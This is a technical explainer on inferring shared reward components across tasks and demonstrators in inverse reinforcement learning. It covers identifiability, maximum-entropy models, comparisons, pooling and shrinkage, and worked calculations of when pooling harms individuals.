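# Transferring shared reward components across tasks and demonstrators

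## Inferring several related rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from how they act. A learner observes a person, an animal or another program doing a task, then looks for a reward function that would explain the behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores states or actions, and it explains the behaviour if the behaviour makes sense as an attempt to get a high total score. Engineers use IRL for tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of merging onto a congested motorway. A designer can reward the car for matching the speed of the traffic, but must then add terms for the gaps in front and behind, and tune all the terms against one another. IRL can instead use existing recordings of drivers who merge successfully.

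Most IRL methods infer one reward from one set of demonstrations (recorded sequences of states and actions). But one person does many tasks, many people do the same task, and the rewards behind this behaviour overlap. For example, someone who dislikes broken glass dislikes it both when loading the dishwasher and when setting the table. Gleave and Habryka (2018) point out in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a learner treats every task separately, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Reusing what the rewards have in common can reduce that number, but it can also lead the learner to attribute to one person a preference that only other people have.

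### States, actions and return

The dishwasher example comes from *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, 2022), which describes a hypothetical household robot that learns chores from its owner. A state describes the situation at one moment, including where the robot's arm is, what it holds and which plates are already in the rack. An action is something the robot can do next, such as gripping or releasing a plate. The dynamics of the environment are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. For example, a wet glass sometimes slips from the robot's grip. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state either an action or a probability for every possible action.

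The discounted return of a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on is

G = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

where r is the reward function and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known r and searches for a policy with the highest expected return. In IRL the learner has the demonstrations and usually the dynamics, and r is the unknown.

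### Why one set of demonstrations fits many rewards

Suppose the robot's owner received a reward of 1 in every state. Every policy would then earn the same return over the same number of steps, so careful loading and smashing the plates would both be optimal. A constant reward is therefore consistent with any demonstration, which Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing in 2000. Less degenerate cases cause more trouble in practice. If the owner never drops a glass, the robot can infer that dropping one was not worth it, but not how bad it would have been.

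More demonstrations of the same task do not solve the problem. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with infinite data. An important family comes from potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from a state s to a state s′, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives each state a number. When the discounted rewards along a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) are summed, all the added terms cancel except −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state s₀, which the demonstrator did not choose, so every policy's return shifts equally and the demonstrator has no reason to act differently.

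This ambiguity is harmless if the robot stays in the same kitchen, since all these rewards lead to the same behaviour there, but it matters once the learner uses the reward elsewhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes the current understanding that demonstrations under one set of dynamics determine only some components of the reward, and that demonstrations of the same reward under as few as two sufficiently different sets of dynamics can resolve the ambiguity.

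### Linear rewards and the maximum-entropy model

To make the search manageable, most of the work on sharing assumes a linear reward:

r(s) = θ·x(s) = θ₁x₁(s) + θ₂x₂(s) + …

The x's are reward features, measured properties of the state such as the number of plates in the rack or whether something has broken. The θ's are weights that set how much each feature counts. Villin and colleagues still call linear rewards standard in 2026. With a linear reward, the return of a whole trajectory is θ·f, where f is the list of its (discounted) feature totals, so the learner needs only these totals from a demonstration to score it.

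People also make mistakes, and a model in which the demonstrator is always optimal has no place for them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model in which better trajectories are merely more likely. When actions have certain outcomes, the probability of a trajectory ζ is

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where Z(θ) adds up the numerators for all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to one. Two trajectories with equal reward are equally likely. One unit more reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely, and two units about 7.4 times. The name comes from the principle behind the formula: among all distributions with the demonstrated average feature totals, this one has the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no preference among trajectories beyond what those totals require.

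The model rules out a constant reward, which would make careful and careless trajectories of the same length equally probable, contrary to the recorded behaviour. But it cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping, because shaping leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. Skalse and colleagues proved that this is also true of the later "causal" version, which conditions each action only on what the demonstrator knew at the time. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recommend the causal version when actions have uncertain outcomes, because the older entropy measure favours actions with unpredictable results.

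Fitting the weights means maximising the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient, the direction in which to change θ, is simply

demonstrated feature totals − feature totals the model predicts

with both terms averaged over trajectories. The learner starts with some weights, computes how a demonstrator with those weights would behave, and compares. If the owner racks more plates than the model predicts, the weight on racked plates goes up. The procedure stops when the totals agree. At that point the model's policy earns the same expected return as the demonstrator under the true reward, provided the true reward is linear in the chosen features. This is a guarantee about performance in that environment, and the weights themselves may still be wrong.

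Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, with 22 features such as road type and left turns. On trips held back from training, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always chose the fastest route.

### Comparisons as data about rewards

Instead of demonstrating, a person can look at two trajectories and say which is better. The usual model of such answers is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the trajectories have returns G₁ and G₂,

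P(person prefers 1 to 2) = exp(βG₁) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

where β sets how reliably the choice follows the returns. With β = 1, a difference of one unit gives the better trajectory a 73% chance of winning, and a difference of three units 95%. Only the difference matters. A chatbot user who marks one of two answers as better supplies data of this form, with one score for each answer in place of the return.

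Comparisons can reveal things that demonstrations hide, since the learner can ask about outcomes, such as a broken glass, that no competent demonstrator would produce. Gleave and Toyer note that comparisons also increase the user's mental workload. Skalse and colleagues proved that, under the Bradley-Terry model, unlimited comparisons between arbitrary fragments of trajectories determine the reward of every possible transition. Comparisons restricted to whole trajectories from the start cannot rule out some potential shaping. The person's errors help because how often someone picks the worse option reveals how close the two are in value, whereas an infallible judge would reveal only their order. The result depends on these errors following the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, which is unlikely with real people.

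### Many tasks or many people

Related rewards arise when one person does many tasks, or when many people do what is nominally the same task, each in their own style. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) gives an example of the first case: someone fetches coffee, drives to work and deals with colleagues, with the same concern for health, money and the law in each task. Gleave and Habryka treat both cases with the same mathematics and assume that the learner knows which demonstrations belong together. Without such labels, the learner first has to sort the demonstrations into groups.

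The same mathematics may describe one person doing several tasks and several people acting in one environment, but the two cases provide different information about rewards. When one person moves between tasks, the environment changes but part of the reward stays the same, and each change can reveal a component of the reward that earlier behaviour did not. Observing more people in the same environment does not do this, because adding the same shaping term to everyone's reward would not change anyone's behaviour. It does show which rewards are common, which helps a learner estimate a new person's reward from a few demonstrations.

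### Forms of sharing

A shared component is any part of a reward function that applies to more than one task or demonstrator. The literature uses four main forms. In the formulas, i stands for one task or demonstrator.

The simplest is a common part plus a specific part:

rᵢ = r_common + r_specific,ᵢ

In Amin and colleagues' set-up, the common part of the reward covers the principles of good driving, and the specific part might reward a completed parallel park. A driver who parks well but boxes in the neighbouring cars scores highly only on the specific part. The learner already knows the specific part and has to infer only the common one, which is easier than separating two unknown parts.

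A reward basis is more flexible. It is a small set of reward functions from which each individual reward is built as a weighted sum:

θᵢ = L sᵢ

Each column of the matrix L holds the weights of one basis reward, and sᵢ holds the coefficients with which task or person i combines them. Mendez and colleagues use this form in their lifelong algorithm. With 70 features and a basis of five, a new task requires five coefficients instead of 70 weights once L is known. This reduction carries a risk, because if someone cares about a feature that has no weight in any column of L, no choice of coefficients can express it.

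With a hierarchical prior, individual rewards are assumed to scatter around a centre:

θᵢ ~ Normal(μ, Σ)

The learner estimates the average μ and the spread Σ from everyone's demonstrations together. No reward is ruled out, but unusual ones need more evidence. Gleave and Habryka's version barely changes the fitting procedure. The gradient for person i is still the demonstrated totals minus the predicted totals, but with λ(θᵢ − θ̄) also subtracted, where θ̄ is the current average of everyone's weights and λ sets the strength of the pull towards it.

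Finally, a learner can reuse the features and fit new weights:

rᵢ(s) = θᵢ·φ(s)

Here φ is a set of features, often the output of a neural network, that the learner has acquired from earlier tasks. Wulfmeier, Ondruska and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a learned reward can transfer between scenarios that have the same feature representation. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) notes that the transfer guarantees for successor features, which predict future feature totals, similarly assume that a shared set of features can represent the future rewards.

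These forms overlap. Under a hierarchical prior, each person's reward is a common part μ plus a personal deviation, and μ is a basis reward whose coefficient is 1 for everybody.

### Pooling and shrinkage

The terms for how much individuals influence one another's estimates come from statistics. No pooling means fitting each individual's reward separately. Complete pooling means fitting one reward to everyone, as Ziebart and colleagues did when they learned a single set of weights for all 25 taxi drivers. Partial pooling means fitting a reward for each individual while letting the estimates influence one another, typically through a hierarchical prior. In Gleave and Habryka's gradient, λ = 0 gives no pooling, and a very large λ approaches complete pooling.

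*A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026), a statistics tutorial, describes complete pooling as a natural first option because it involves the fewest parameters, and rates it as more robust than no pooling for predicting unseen data. However, complete pooling can misrepresent people who disagree. If half of a household puts glasses in the top rack (a weight of +1) and the other half avoids it (−1), the average weight is 0, and the pooled reward describes a person with no preference, which fits nobody in the household.

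Partial pooling moves each estimate towards the group average, an effect statisticians call shrinkage. How far an estimate moves depends on the evidence behind it. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) shows this by altering the data for one of several trial sites. The amount of shrinkage changes drastically with how uncertain that site's estimate is relative to the overall average. If a model is roughly right about how much rewards vary between people, its estimate for a person with two demonstrations will be close to the group average, while its estimate for a person with two hundred will mostly reflect that person's own behaviour.

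### Measuring transfer

Whether sharing has helped depends on which rewards are compared. Let A(j, i) be the quality of the reward for task i after the learner has gone through tasks 1 to j, and let A₀(i) be the quality of a reward learned from task i's demonstrations alone. Let T be the last task.

| Term | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Forward transfer | Earlier tasks improve the reward for a later one, or reduce the demonstrations it needs | A(i, i) − A₀(i), or the number of demonstrations saved at equal quality |
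| Backward transfer | Later tasks improve the reward already learned for an earlier one | A(T, i) − A(i, i) |
| Negative transfer | Sharing makes a reward worse than learning it alone | A(j, i) − A₀(i) is below zero |

The measures come from continual learning, the study of systems that learn tasks in sequence, and papers in that field define them differently. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) measures forward transfer as in the table, by comparing the learner's performance on a task with that of a model trained only on that task. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) instead tests the learner on a task before training on it, and compares the result with that of an untrained or reference model. A method can do badly on this second test and still learn the task from one or two demonstrations when a fresh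 learner needs fifty.

Negative transfer is also easy to confuse with negative backward transfer. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) equates large negative backward transfer with forgetting. Suppose a reward would have an error of 10 if learned alone, sharing lowers the error to 6, and later tasks then raise it to 8. Backward transfer is negative because the later tasks raised the error, but there is no negative transfer because the error is still below 10.

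All this requires some way to measure the quality of a learned reward. In simulations the true reward is known, and Mendez and colleagues compare it directly with the learned one after putting both on a common scale. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare policies, because two nearly identical rewards can produce very different behaviour. They use the true reward to calculate how far the return of the learned reward's policy falls short of the demonstrator's. With real people no true reward is available, so researchers test how well the learned reward predicts held-out behaviour or choices. A reward can pass that test and still be wrong about situations that never came up.

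## Proofs about what several tasks reveal

Amin and colleagues worked out how much a learner can find out about one person's reward by watching that person do a series of tasks, a problem they call repeated IRL.

### Repeated IRL and behavioural equivalence

The common part of the reward, θ\*, is unknown to the learner and gives every state a number between −1 and 1. Task t adds a known reward Rₜ, and the person acts optimally for the sum

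rₜ(s) = θ\*(s) + Rₜ(s)

The environment can also change between tasks, but the learner always knows its dynamics.

Amin and colleagues call two candidate rewards θ and θ′ behaviourally equivalent if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies for every environment and every task reward R. They proved that this happens exactly when θ and θ′ differ by the same amount in every state.

Adding a constant to θ does not change which behavior is optimal. For the converse, suppose θ − θ′ is larger in state j than in state i, and let the task reward be R = −θ′. Someone with θ′ then earns zero in every state, while someone with θ earns more in j than in i. Suppose both start in i and can either stay there for good or move to j for good. Staying is optimal under θ′ but not under θ, so this task separates the two candidates.

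The learner removes the leftover constant by setting the reward of a reference state to zero. The known task rewards also fix the scale of θ\*. If those rewards were all zero, doubling θ\* would not change optimal behaviour.

### When the learner chooses the tasks

A learner that can design the tasks can find θ\* by binary search. In Amin and colleagues' proof, a person in any state except the reference state can either stay there forever or move to the reference state and remain there at reward zero. The person stays in state s if θ\*(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. The learner chooses R(s), so each task shows whether θ\*(s) is above or below the threshold −R(s). If the learner sets the threshold at the middle of the remaining range, the person's choice halves that range.

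For a state with θ\* = 0.3, the first three tasks go as follows.

| Task reward R | θ\* + R | Person's choice | Remaining range for θ\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before any task) | | | −1 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.3 | stays | 0 to 1 |
| −0.5 | −0.2 | leaves | 0 to 0.5 |
| −0.25 | 0.05 | stays | 0.25 to 0.5 |

After n tasks, the midpoint of the range is within 2⁻ⁿ of the truth, so the learner needs O(log 1/ε) demonstrations to bring the error down to at most ε. Seven are enough for ε = 0.01. The number does not depend on how many states there are, because each demonstration includes the person's choice in every state and the learner can run all the searches at once. Later tasks also improve the learner's estimate of the reward in earlier ones, which is a form of backward transfer, although the learner already knew how to behave in those tasks.

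This setting favours the learner, because each "demonstration" gives the person's complete optimal behaviour and the learner can choose any environment. Amin and colleagues also considered a learner that can change the task reward but not the environment. This learner can still identify θ\* if the available policies differ enough in the states they visit. If the person's actions don't affect what happens, the learner can't infer anything about θ\* from their behaviour.

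### When the learner takes tasks as they come

A household robot does not choose its chores, and it may get the same one every day. It can then copy the first demonstration without learning anything more about its owner, which is fine as long as nothing changes. Since a learner given tasks in an arbitrary order may never identify θ\*, Amin and colleagues bound the number of mistakes it makes instead. In each task, the learner proposes a policy. If the policy's return is more than ε below the optimum, this counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the optimal behaviour.

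The learner keeps track of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions that contains all the remaining candidates for θ\*. Here d is the number of states, or the number of features if the reward is linear. The learner acts as if the ellipsoid's centre, c, were the true θ\*. Let x list the discounted share of time that the learner's policy spends in each state, and let x\* do the same for the person's policy. When the learner makes a mistake, two inequalities hold:

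(θ\* + R)·(x\* − x) > ε

(c + R)·(x\* − x) ≤ 0

The first restates that the learner's policy was more than ε too low, and the second that this policy was the best one for c + R. Subtracting them eliminates the task reward:

(θ\* − c)·(x\* − x) > ε

So θ\* lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards everything on the other side and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. By a standard result from linear programming, the new ellipsoid's volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the old one's. With d = 10, each mistake removes at least 4% of the volume.

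The shrinking must stop eventually, because the learner discards only candidates that differ from θ\* by more than ε/2 in at least one coordinate, so a small region around θ\* always survives. Comparing the initial volume with the smallest possible final volume gives a limit of 2d(d+1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, or O(d² log(d/ε)). For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065. That is a lot of corrections for ten numbers, but the limit doesn't depend on the number of tasks, and it holds even if an adversary chooses them. A learner that started afresh each time could need a demonstration in every task.

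Amin and colleagues also proved that any algorithm must make at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. Their adversary tests one coordinate at a time and sets R so that, given the learner's information, θ\* + R is equally likely to be positive or negative. The learner can therefore only guess, and is wrong half the time. This leaves a gap of roughly a factor of d between the lower bound and the best algorithm in their paper.

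Real people usually demonstrate a single trajectory. In the version for sampled trajectories, the person watches the learner act and objects when an action loses more than ε. They then demonstrate from the state where the learner went wrong, because a new run from the start might never reach it. Single trajectories vary by chance, so the learner averages a batch of corrections before each cut. With probability 1 − δ, the number of mistakes stays within a limit that rises to about (d²/ε²) log(d/(δε)). The extra factor of 1/ε² is 100 when ε = 0.1.

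### Two ambiguities that sharing creates

These proofs depend heavily on the learner knowing the task rewards. Suppose instead that it has to infer both the common and the specific parts. For any function f,

r_common + r_specific,ᵢ = (r_common + f) + (r_specific,ᵢ − f)

Adding f to the common part and subtracting it from every specific part leaves the total reward in each task unchanged, so behaviour in those tasks cannot favour one split over the other. For example, f = −r_common makes the common part zero and adds r_common to every specific part. If the task-specific rewards are known, f must be zero, because any other value would make the specific parts wrong. A learner without them has to choose a split by some other rule, usually a penalty on the specific parts.

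Different penalties divide the same total weights differently between common and specific parts. Suppose the total weight on a feature is 1 in two tasks and 4 in a third. Penalising the squares of the specific weights makes the common weight the mean, 2, and leaves specific weights of −1, −1 and 2. A sparsity penalty, which adds up the absolute sizes of the specific weights, makes the common weight the median, 1, and leaves specific weights of 0, 0 and 3. Both splits predict the same behaviour in all three tasks. But in a fourth task whose specific weight is known to be zero, the squared penalty gives a total weight of 2 and the sparsity penalty gives 1. The squared penalty suits tasks that all differ a little, and the sparsity penalty suits tasks that mostly agree, with a few large exceptions. Any robot that learns both parts from demonstrations has to rely on an assumption of this kind.

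A reward basis has a similar problem. For any invertible matrix A,

θᵢ = L sᵢ = (LA)(A⁻¹sᵢ)

so the learner can remix the members of the basis and adjust everyone's coefficients to compensate. Suppose one basis consists of "tidiness" and "speed", and someone's coefficients are 2 and 1. With the basis "tidiness plus speed" and "tidiness minus speed", coefficients of 1.5 and 0.5 give exactly the same reward. If the learner only uses the finished reward, this does no harm. It becomes a problem when someone labels a column of L "safety", or compares coefficients from two separately fitted models.

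Penalising the squared sizes of L and the coefficients rules out stretched versions of the basis, but not rotated ones, since a rotation leaves these sizes unchanged. If some tasks involve only tidiness and others only speed, a sparsity penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients (with the columns of L held to a fixed length) favours the basis that keeps the two qualities separate. The order and signs of the columns remain arbitrary, and if every task mixes both qualities, the sparsest basis may not be the meaningful one. Knowing some tasks' full rewards does not help, because remixing leaves every θᵢ unchanged. However, if the basis has K members, knowing the coefficients of K tasks rules out remixing, provided those coefficients are linearly independent.

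In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) look for the smallest basis that fits a single demonstrator whose reward changes over time, treating each time step as a task. They minimise the rank of the matrix of rewards, which is the number of basis members needed to build all the rewards. This addresses the number of members, but the remixing identity still applies to the choice of members.

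### Experts in different environments

Changes in the environment can stand in for known task rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied demonstrators who follow a maximum-entropy model. Suppose the learner knows such a person's exact policy π. For any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

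explains that policy perfectly. Here λ is the amount of randomness in the person's choices, and the average E is over the states s′ that can follow action a. The terms in v are potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. One policy therefore leaves one unknown number per state, however precisely the learner knows it.

The average depends on the dynamics, so a second environment gives a second expression for the same r, with its own unknown v. With n states and k actions, setting the two expressions equal gives nk equations in 2n unknowns. If the environments differ enough, these equations determine r up to a constant. Two different discount factors in the same environment can also be enough.

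Two environments can therefore be enough where Amin and colleagues' learner needed a series of tasks. This is because the demonstrator's randomness shows how much better one option is than another, just as errors in comparisons do.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to test the requirement. A matrix built from the two environments' transition probabilities and discount factors must have rank 2n − 1. In simulations with 18 states, all 100 randomly generated pairs of environments passed.

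In many realistic problems, however, no number of experts can identify the full reward, because the state includes something that nobody's actions affect, such as the weather or the stock market. Someone may love sunny days, but their actions won't show it because they can't make the sun shine. Rolland and colleagues found this in a model of a company's investment decisions with 400 states, where the rank was 552 instead of the required 799. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital and investment), the weights became exactly identifiable.

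Transfer also doesn't require identifying the reward fully. In a simulated grid with changing winds, observing four experts, each under a different wind distribution, was enough to train an optimal policy for any other distribution, even though part of the reward remained unknown. Rolland and colleagues show that such transfer works when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow down the possible rewards any further.

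All these results assume exact knowledge of the experts' policies, but in practice the learner has only a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the rank test can then be badly misleading. Their example has two states, and the expert earns a reward in only one of them. The expert's actions have no effect in one environment, and in the other a single action has a tiny effect. This pair of environments passes the test. However, the opposite reward, which penalises the state the expert likes, explains the behaviour in both almost perfectly, because the expert had almost no influence over which state it was in. In a third environment where actions matter, a learner with this opposite reward heads for the wrong state.

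Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has its own set of reward changes that leave behaviour there unaltered, and the angle α measures how differently the two sets are oriented, leaving aside the constants that they share. Their limit on the loss in a new environment is proportional to

ε̂ / sin²(α/2)

where ε̂ is how far the experts fall short of optimal under the learned reward. For small angles, halving α makes the limit four times as large. In their grid experiments, two experts faced winds in different directions, and stronger winds increased the angle and improved transfer to a third wind direction. But the smallest data set had 1,000 demonstrations, far more than anyone would give a household robot.

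A learner that can choose among environments can need fewer demonstrations. Villin and colleagues have it try each available environment in turn, then repeatedly pick the one that would add most to what it knows about the reward. They proved that the loss across the available environments falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. If a new environment depends on something that none of the available ones could reveal, part of the loss remains however many demonstrations the learner collects. In a test with 100 random mazes, a learner that chose by information from the start was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through the mazes was after 100. It often picked mazes with no route to any goal, where an expert's random wandering shows that all the reachable squares are worth the same. Choosing brought no benefit when all the environments revealed the same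 information.

The need for several environments extends beyond demonstrations. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also considered comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and assumed that all feedback was free of error. Even unlimited feedback in one environment left part of the reward undetermined. Demonstrations narrowed the reward most when there were five pieces of feedback, while comparisons narrowed it most when feedback was unlimited.

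The alternative is to resolve the ambiguity with an assumption. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, transfer a reward from a single environment by fixing its average value in each state under some reference policy. For example, a researcher might assume that doing nothing always earns zero reward. This picks out one reward, and their method reduces the effect of estimation errors on results in the new environment. But researchers cannot verify the assumption from the demonstrations, and if doing nothing is worse in some states than in others, the transferred reward can be wrong.

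### Where people break the assumptions

The repeated-IRL proofs require optimal behaviour, and a single suboptimal choice can make the binary search permanently rule out the true value of θ\*. In the third task of the example, staying was worth 0.05 and leaving was worth 0, so a maximum-entropy demonstrator would leave 49% of the time. If the demonstrator leaves, the learner concludes that θ\* is between 0 and 0.25, and no later task can recover the true value of 0.3. Binary search makes the two options as nearly equal as possible, which is when people's choices are least reliable. One bad correction can also make the ellipsoid algorithm discard the half of the ellipsoid that contains θ\*.

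The results for noisy experts allow for mistakes only if they follow a particular formula. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that humans do not follow this idealised model, though their results also hold for a broader family of formulas. Villin and colleagues proved that when the model of the expert is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. This result is reassuring for small lapses, but less so for systematic biases, which more demonstrations would not average out.

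Assuming that the task reward R is known is realistic for a parking manoeuvre, but much less so for "make the kitchen nice". If a designer's R is too low by the same amount in every task, the learner still behaves correctly because it adds the missing amount to θ\*. If the errors vary between tasks, there may be no single θ\* that fits every task. In the ellipsoid algorithm, an error in R of up to ε/2 per state cannot put θ\* on the wrong side of a cut, but a larger one can.

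People's general concerns also change. A driver who is late for work may care less about courtesy than the same driver on a Sunday. Shehab and colleagues let the reward change over time and look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the behaviour in it. They proved that this gives the minimum number of changes. Some preference for simplicity is necessary because, if the reward can change freely at every step, infinitely many reward sequences fit the same behaviour.

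Finally, the results on several experts assume that they all have the same reward. Cao and colleagues' theorem shows that if two environments differ enough, either no reward fits both experts or the reward is unique up to a constant. With perfect data, a learner could therefore often discover that two people have different rewards. But with only a few noisy demonstrations from each, a real difference is hard to distinguish from sampling error, and a learner that assumes a common reward will fit a compromise between the two rewards.

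## Calculating the gain and the harm from pooling people

A short calculation with a single reward weight shows how much partial pooling helps on average, and whom it hurts.

### The best compromise for one weight

Let θ be the weight that someone puts on having glasses in the top rack. Across people, θ has mean m and variance τ², and for now the learner knows both. From one person's n demonstrations alone, the learner gets an estimate y. This estimate is right on average but varies by chance, with variance v = σ²/n, where σ² is the variance after a single demonstration. Partial pooling mixes y with the group mean:

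θ̂ = w·y + (1 − w)·m

If the person's true weight lies a distance d from the mean, the expected squared error of θ̂ is

w²v + (1 − w)²d²

The first term comes from noise in the demonstrations and the second from the pull towards the mean. Averaging over everyone replaces d² with τ². Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero then gives the best weight on the person's own data:

w = τ² / (τ² + v)

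With this choice the average squared error is wv. If τ² equals v, the estimate moves halfway to the mean and the average squared error halves (Efron, 2010, *The Future of Indirect Evidence*).

Suppose m = 1, τ = 0.5 and σ = 2. After four demonstrations, v is 1, so w is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2, and four fifths of the estimate comes from other people.

| Average squared error | 4 demonstrations | 16 demonstrations | 100 demonstrations |
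|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.040 |
| Complete pooling | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.250 |
| Partial pooling | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.034 |

Substituting v = σ²/n turns the average error under partial pooling into σ²/(n + σ²/τ²). A learner without pooling would need σ²/τ² more demonstrations per person to reach the same error. Here that is 16 more, however many the person has already given. If people varied four times as much, with τ = 2, it would be only one more. Pooling therefore helps most when people are alike, each demonstration is noisy, and demonstrations are few.

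### When pooling makes one person worse off

Pooling harms someone whose true weight is −1, meaning they want glasses kept out of the top rack. After four demonstrations their expected estimate is 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = +0.6, which has the wrong sign. The squared error is 2.60, with 0.04 from noise and 2.56 from the pull toward the group mean, compared with 1.0 if the learner had used only that person's demonstrations. After sixteen demonstrations the expected estimate is still only zero, because the group mean counts for as much as sixteen demonstrations.

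Pooling harms a person when w²v + (1 − w)²d² is larger than v. Rearranging gives d² > v(1 + w)/(1 − w), and substituting the formula for w leaves

d² > 2τ² + v

With four demonstrations, the threshold for d² is 1.5, so pooling harms people whose weights are below −0.22 or above 2.22. The table shows results for the person with weight −1 as the number of demonstrations increases. The last column gives the share of people whom pooling harms if weights are normally distributed.

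| Demonstrations | w | Expected estimate | Error with pooling | Error alone | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | +0.60 | 2.60 | 1.00 | 1.4% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.06 | 0.25 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 0.86 | −0.72 | 0.106 | 0.040 | 14% |
| 400 | 0.96 | −0.92 | 0.015 | 0.010 | 15% |

More data shrinks the harm to this person, but it also lowers the threshold, so pooling does slight harm to more people. The share of people harmed approaches 16%, by which point the differences are negligible.

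The harm fades only if the demonstrations reveal something about the weight being estimated. Careful demonstrations reveal little about the weight on a broken glass, so v stays large, w stays near zero, and the estimate for that person stays near the group's weight indefinitely.

Efron and Morris (1975) describe a well-known test of pooling on real data in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*. They used the batting averages of 18 baseball players after 45 attempts each to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. On a scale where v = 1, they estimated τ at 0.51 and w at 0.21, almost the same as in the worked example. Pooling reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01 and gave better predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

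One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whose earlier seasons had shown him to be an exceptional hitter. He began the season at 0.400, pooling lowered the prediction to 0.290, and he went on to hit 0.346. The pooled prediction was therefore about as far off as his early average. But pooling would have given the same prediction even if his start had owed nothing to luck, which would then have been much too low. Efron calls this the Clemente problem. In his *Rejoinder* (2010) to comments on the article, he asks readers to imagine the same numbers as cure rates for 18 experimental drugs, where lowering the estimate for the best drug would be harder to accept.

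### A basis that is too small

Shrinkage leaves every reward possible, but a fixed reward basis does not. Take three features: plates racked, speed and quiet. Suppose that earlier owners of a household robot either wanted fast work and put up with noise, or wanted quiet and put up with slow work. Two basis rewards then describe them all:

(1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, −1)

A new owner values racked plates, speed and quiet equally, so the true weights are (1, 1, 1). If errors in the three weights count equally, the closest reward in the basis is (1, 0, 0), which ignores speed and noise. The squared error is 2, and more demonstrations from the owner would not reduce it.

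Whether the basis is still worth using depends on how much noise it removes. If the errors in the d separate weights are independent and each has variance v, fitting K coefficients instead removes (d − K)v of squared error. It adds r², the squared distance from the person's true reward to the nearest reward the basis can express. The basis therefore harms a person when

r² > (d − K)v

For the new owner r² is 2 and, with σ = 2 as before, (d − K)v is 4/n. This is less than r² from the third demonstration onwards, so the basis does harm from then on. After four demonstrations the total error is 4.0 with the basis and 3.0 without it, and after a hundred it is 2.08 with the basis and 0.12 without it. With 70 features and five basis rewards, the saving would be 65v, so even a basis that left something out could help for much longer. But v eventually becomes small enough for any missing preference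 to outweigh the saving.

Such gaps are likely in a large population. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (2023) notes that, as the number of tasks grows, it becomes difficult to fit them all into exactly the same subspace (the set of rewards that a basis can express). The learner could enlarge the basis, but only after detecting that someone does not fit. Minimising total error also gives little reason to include a direction that matters to only one person.

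### Learning the spread between people

The calculations so far treat m and τ as known. In practice, the learner must estimate both from the same demonstrations. The individual estimates have variance τ² + v, so the learner can estimate τ² by measuring that variance and subtracting v. If the result is negative, it sets τ² to zero, which means complete pooling.

*Small Area Shrinkage Estimation* (2012), a work on estimates for many small populations, gives the price of this step. Estimating τ² adds 2v(1 − w) to the total expected error, shared among everyone in the group. Estimating the mean adds another v(1 − w). For k people with four demonstrations each, the average error in the worked example becomes

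0.20 + 2.4/k

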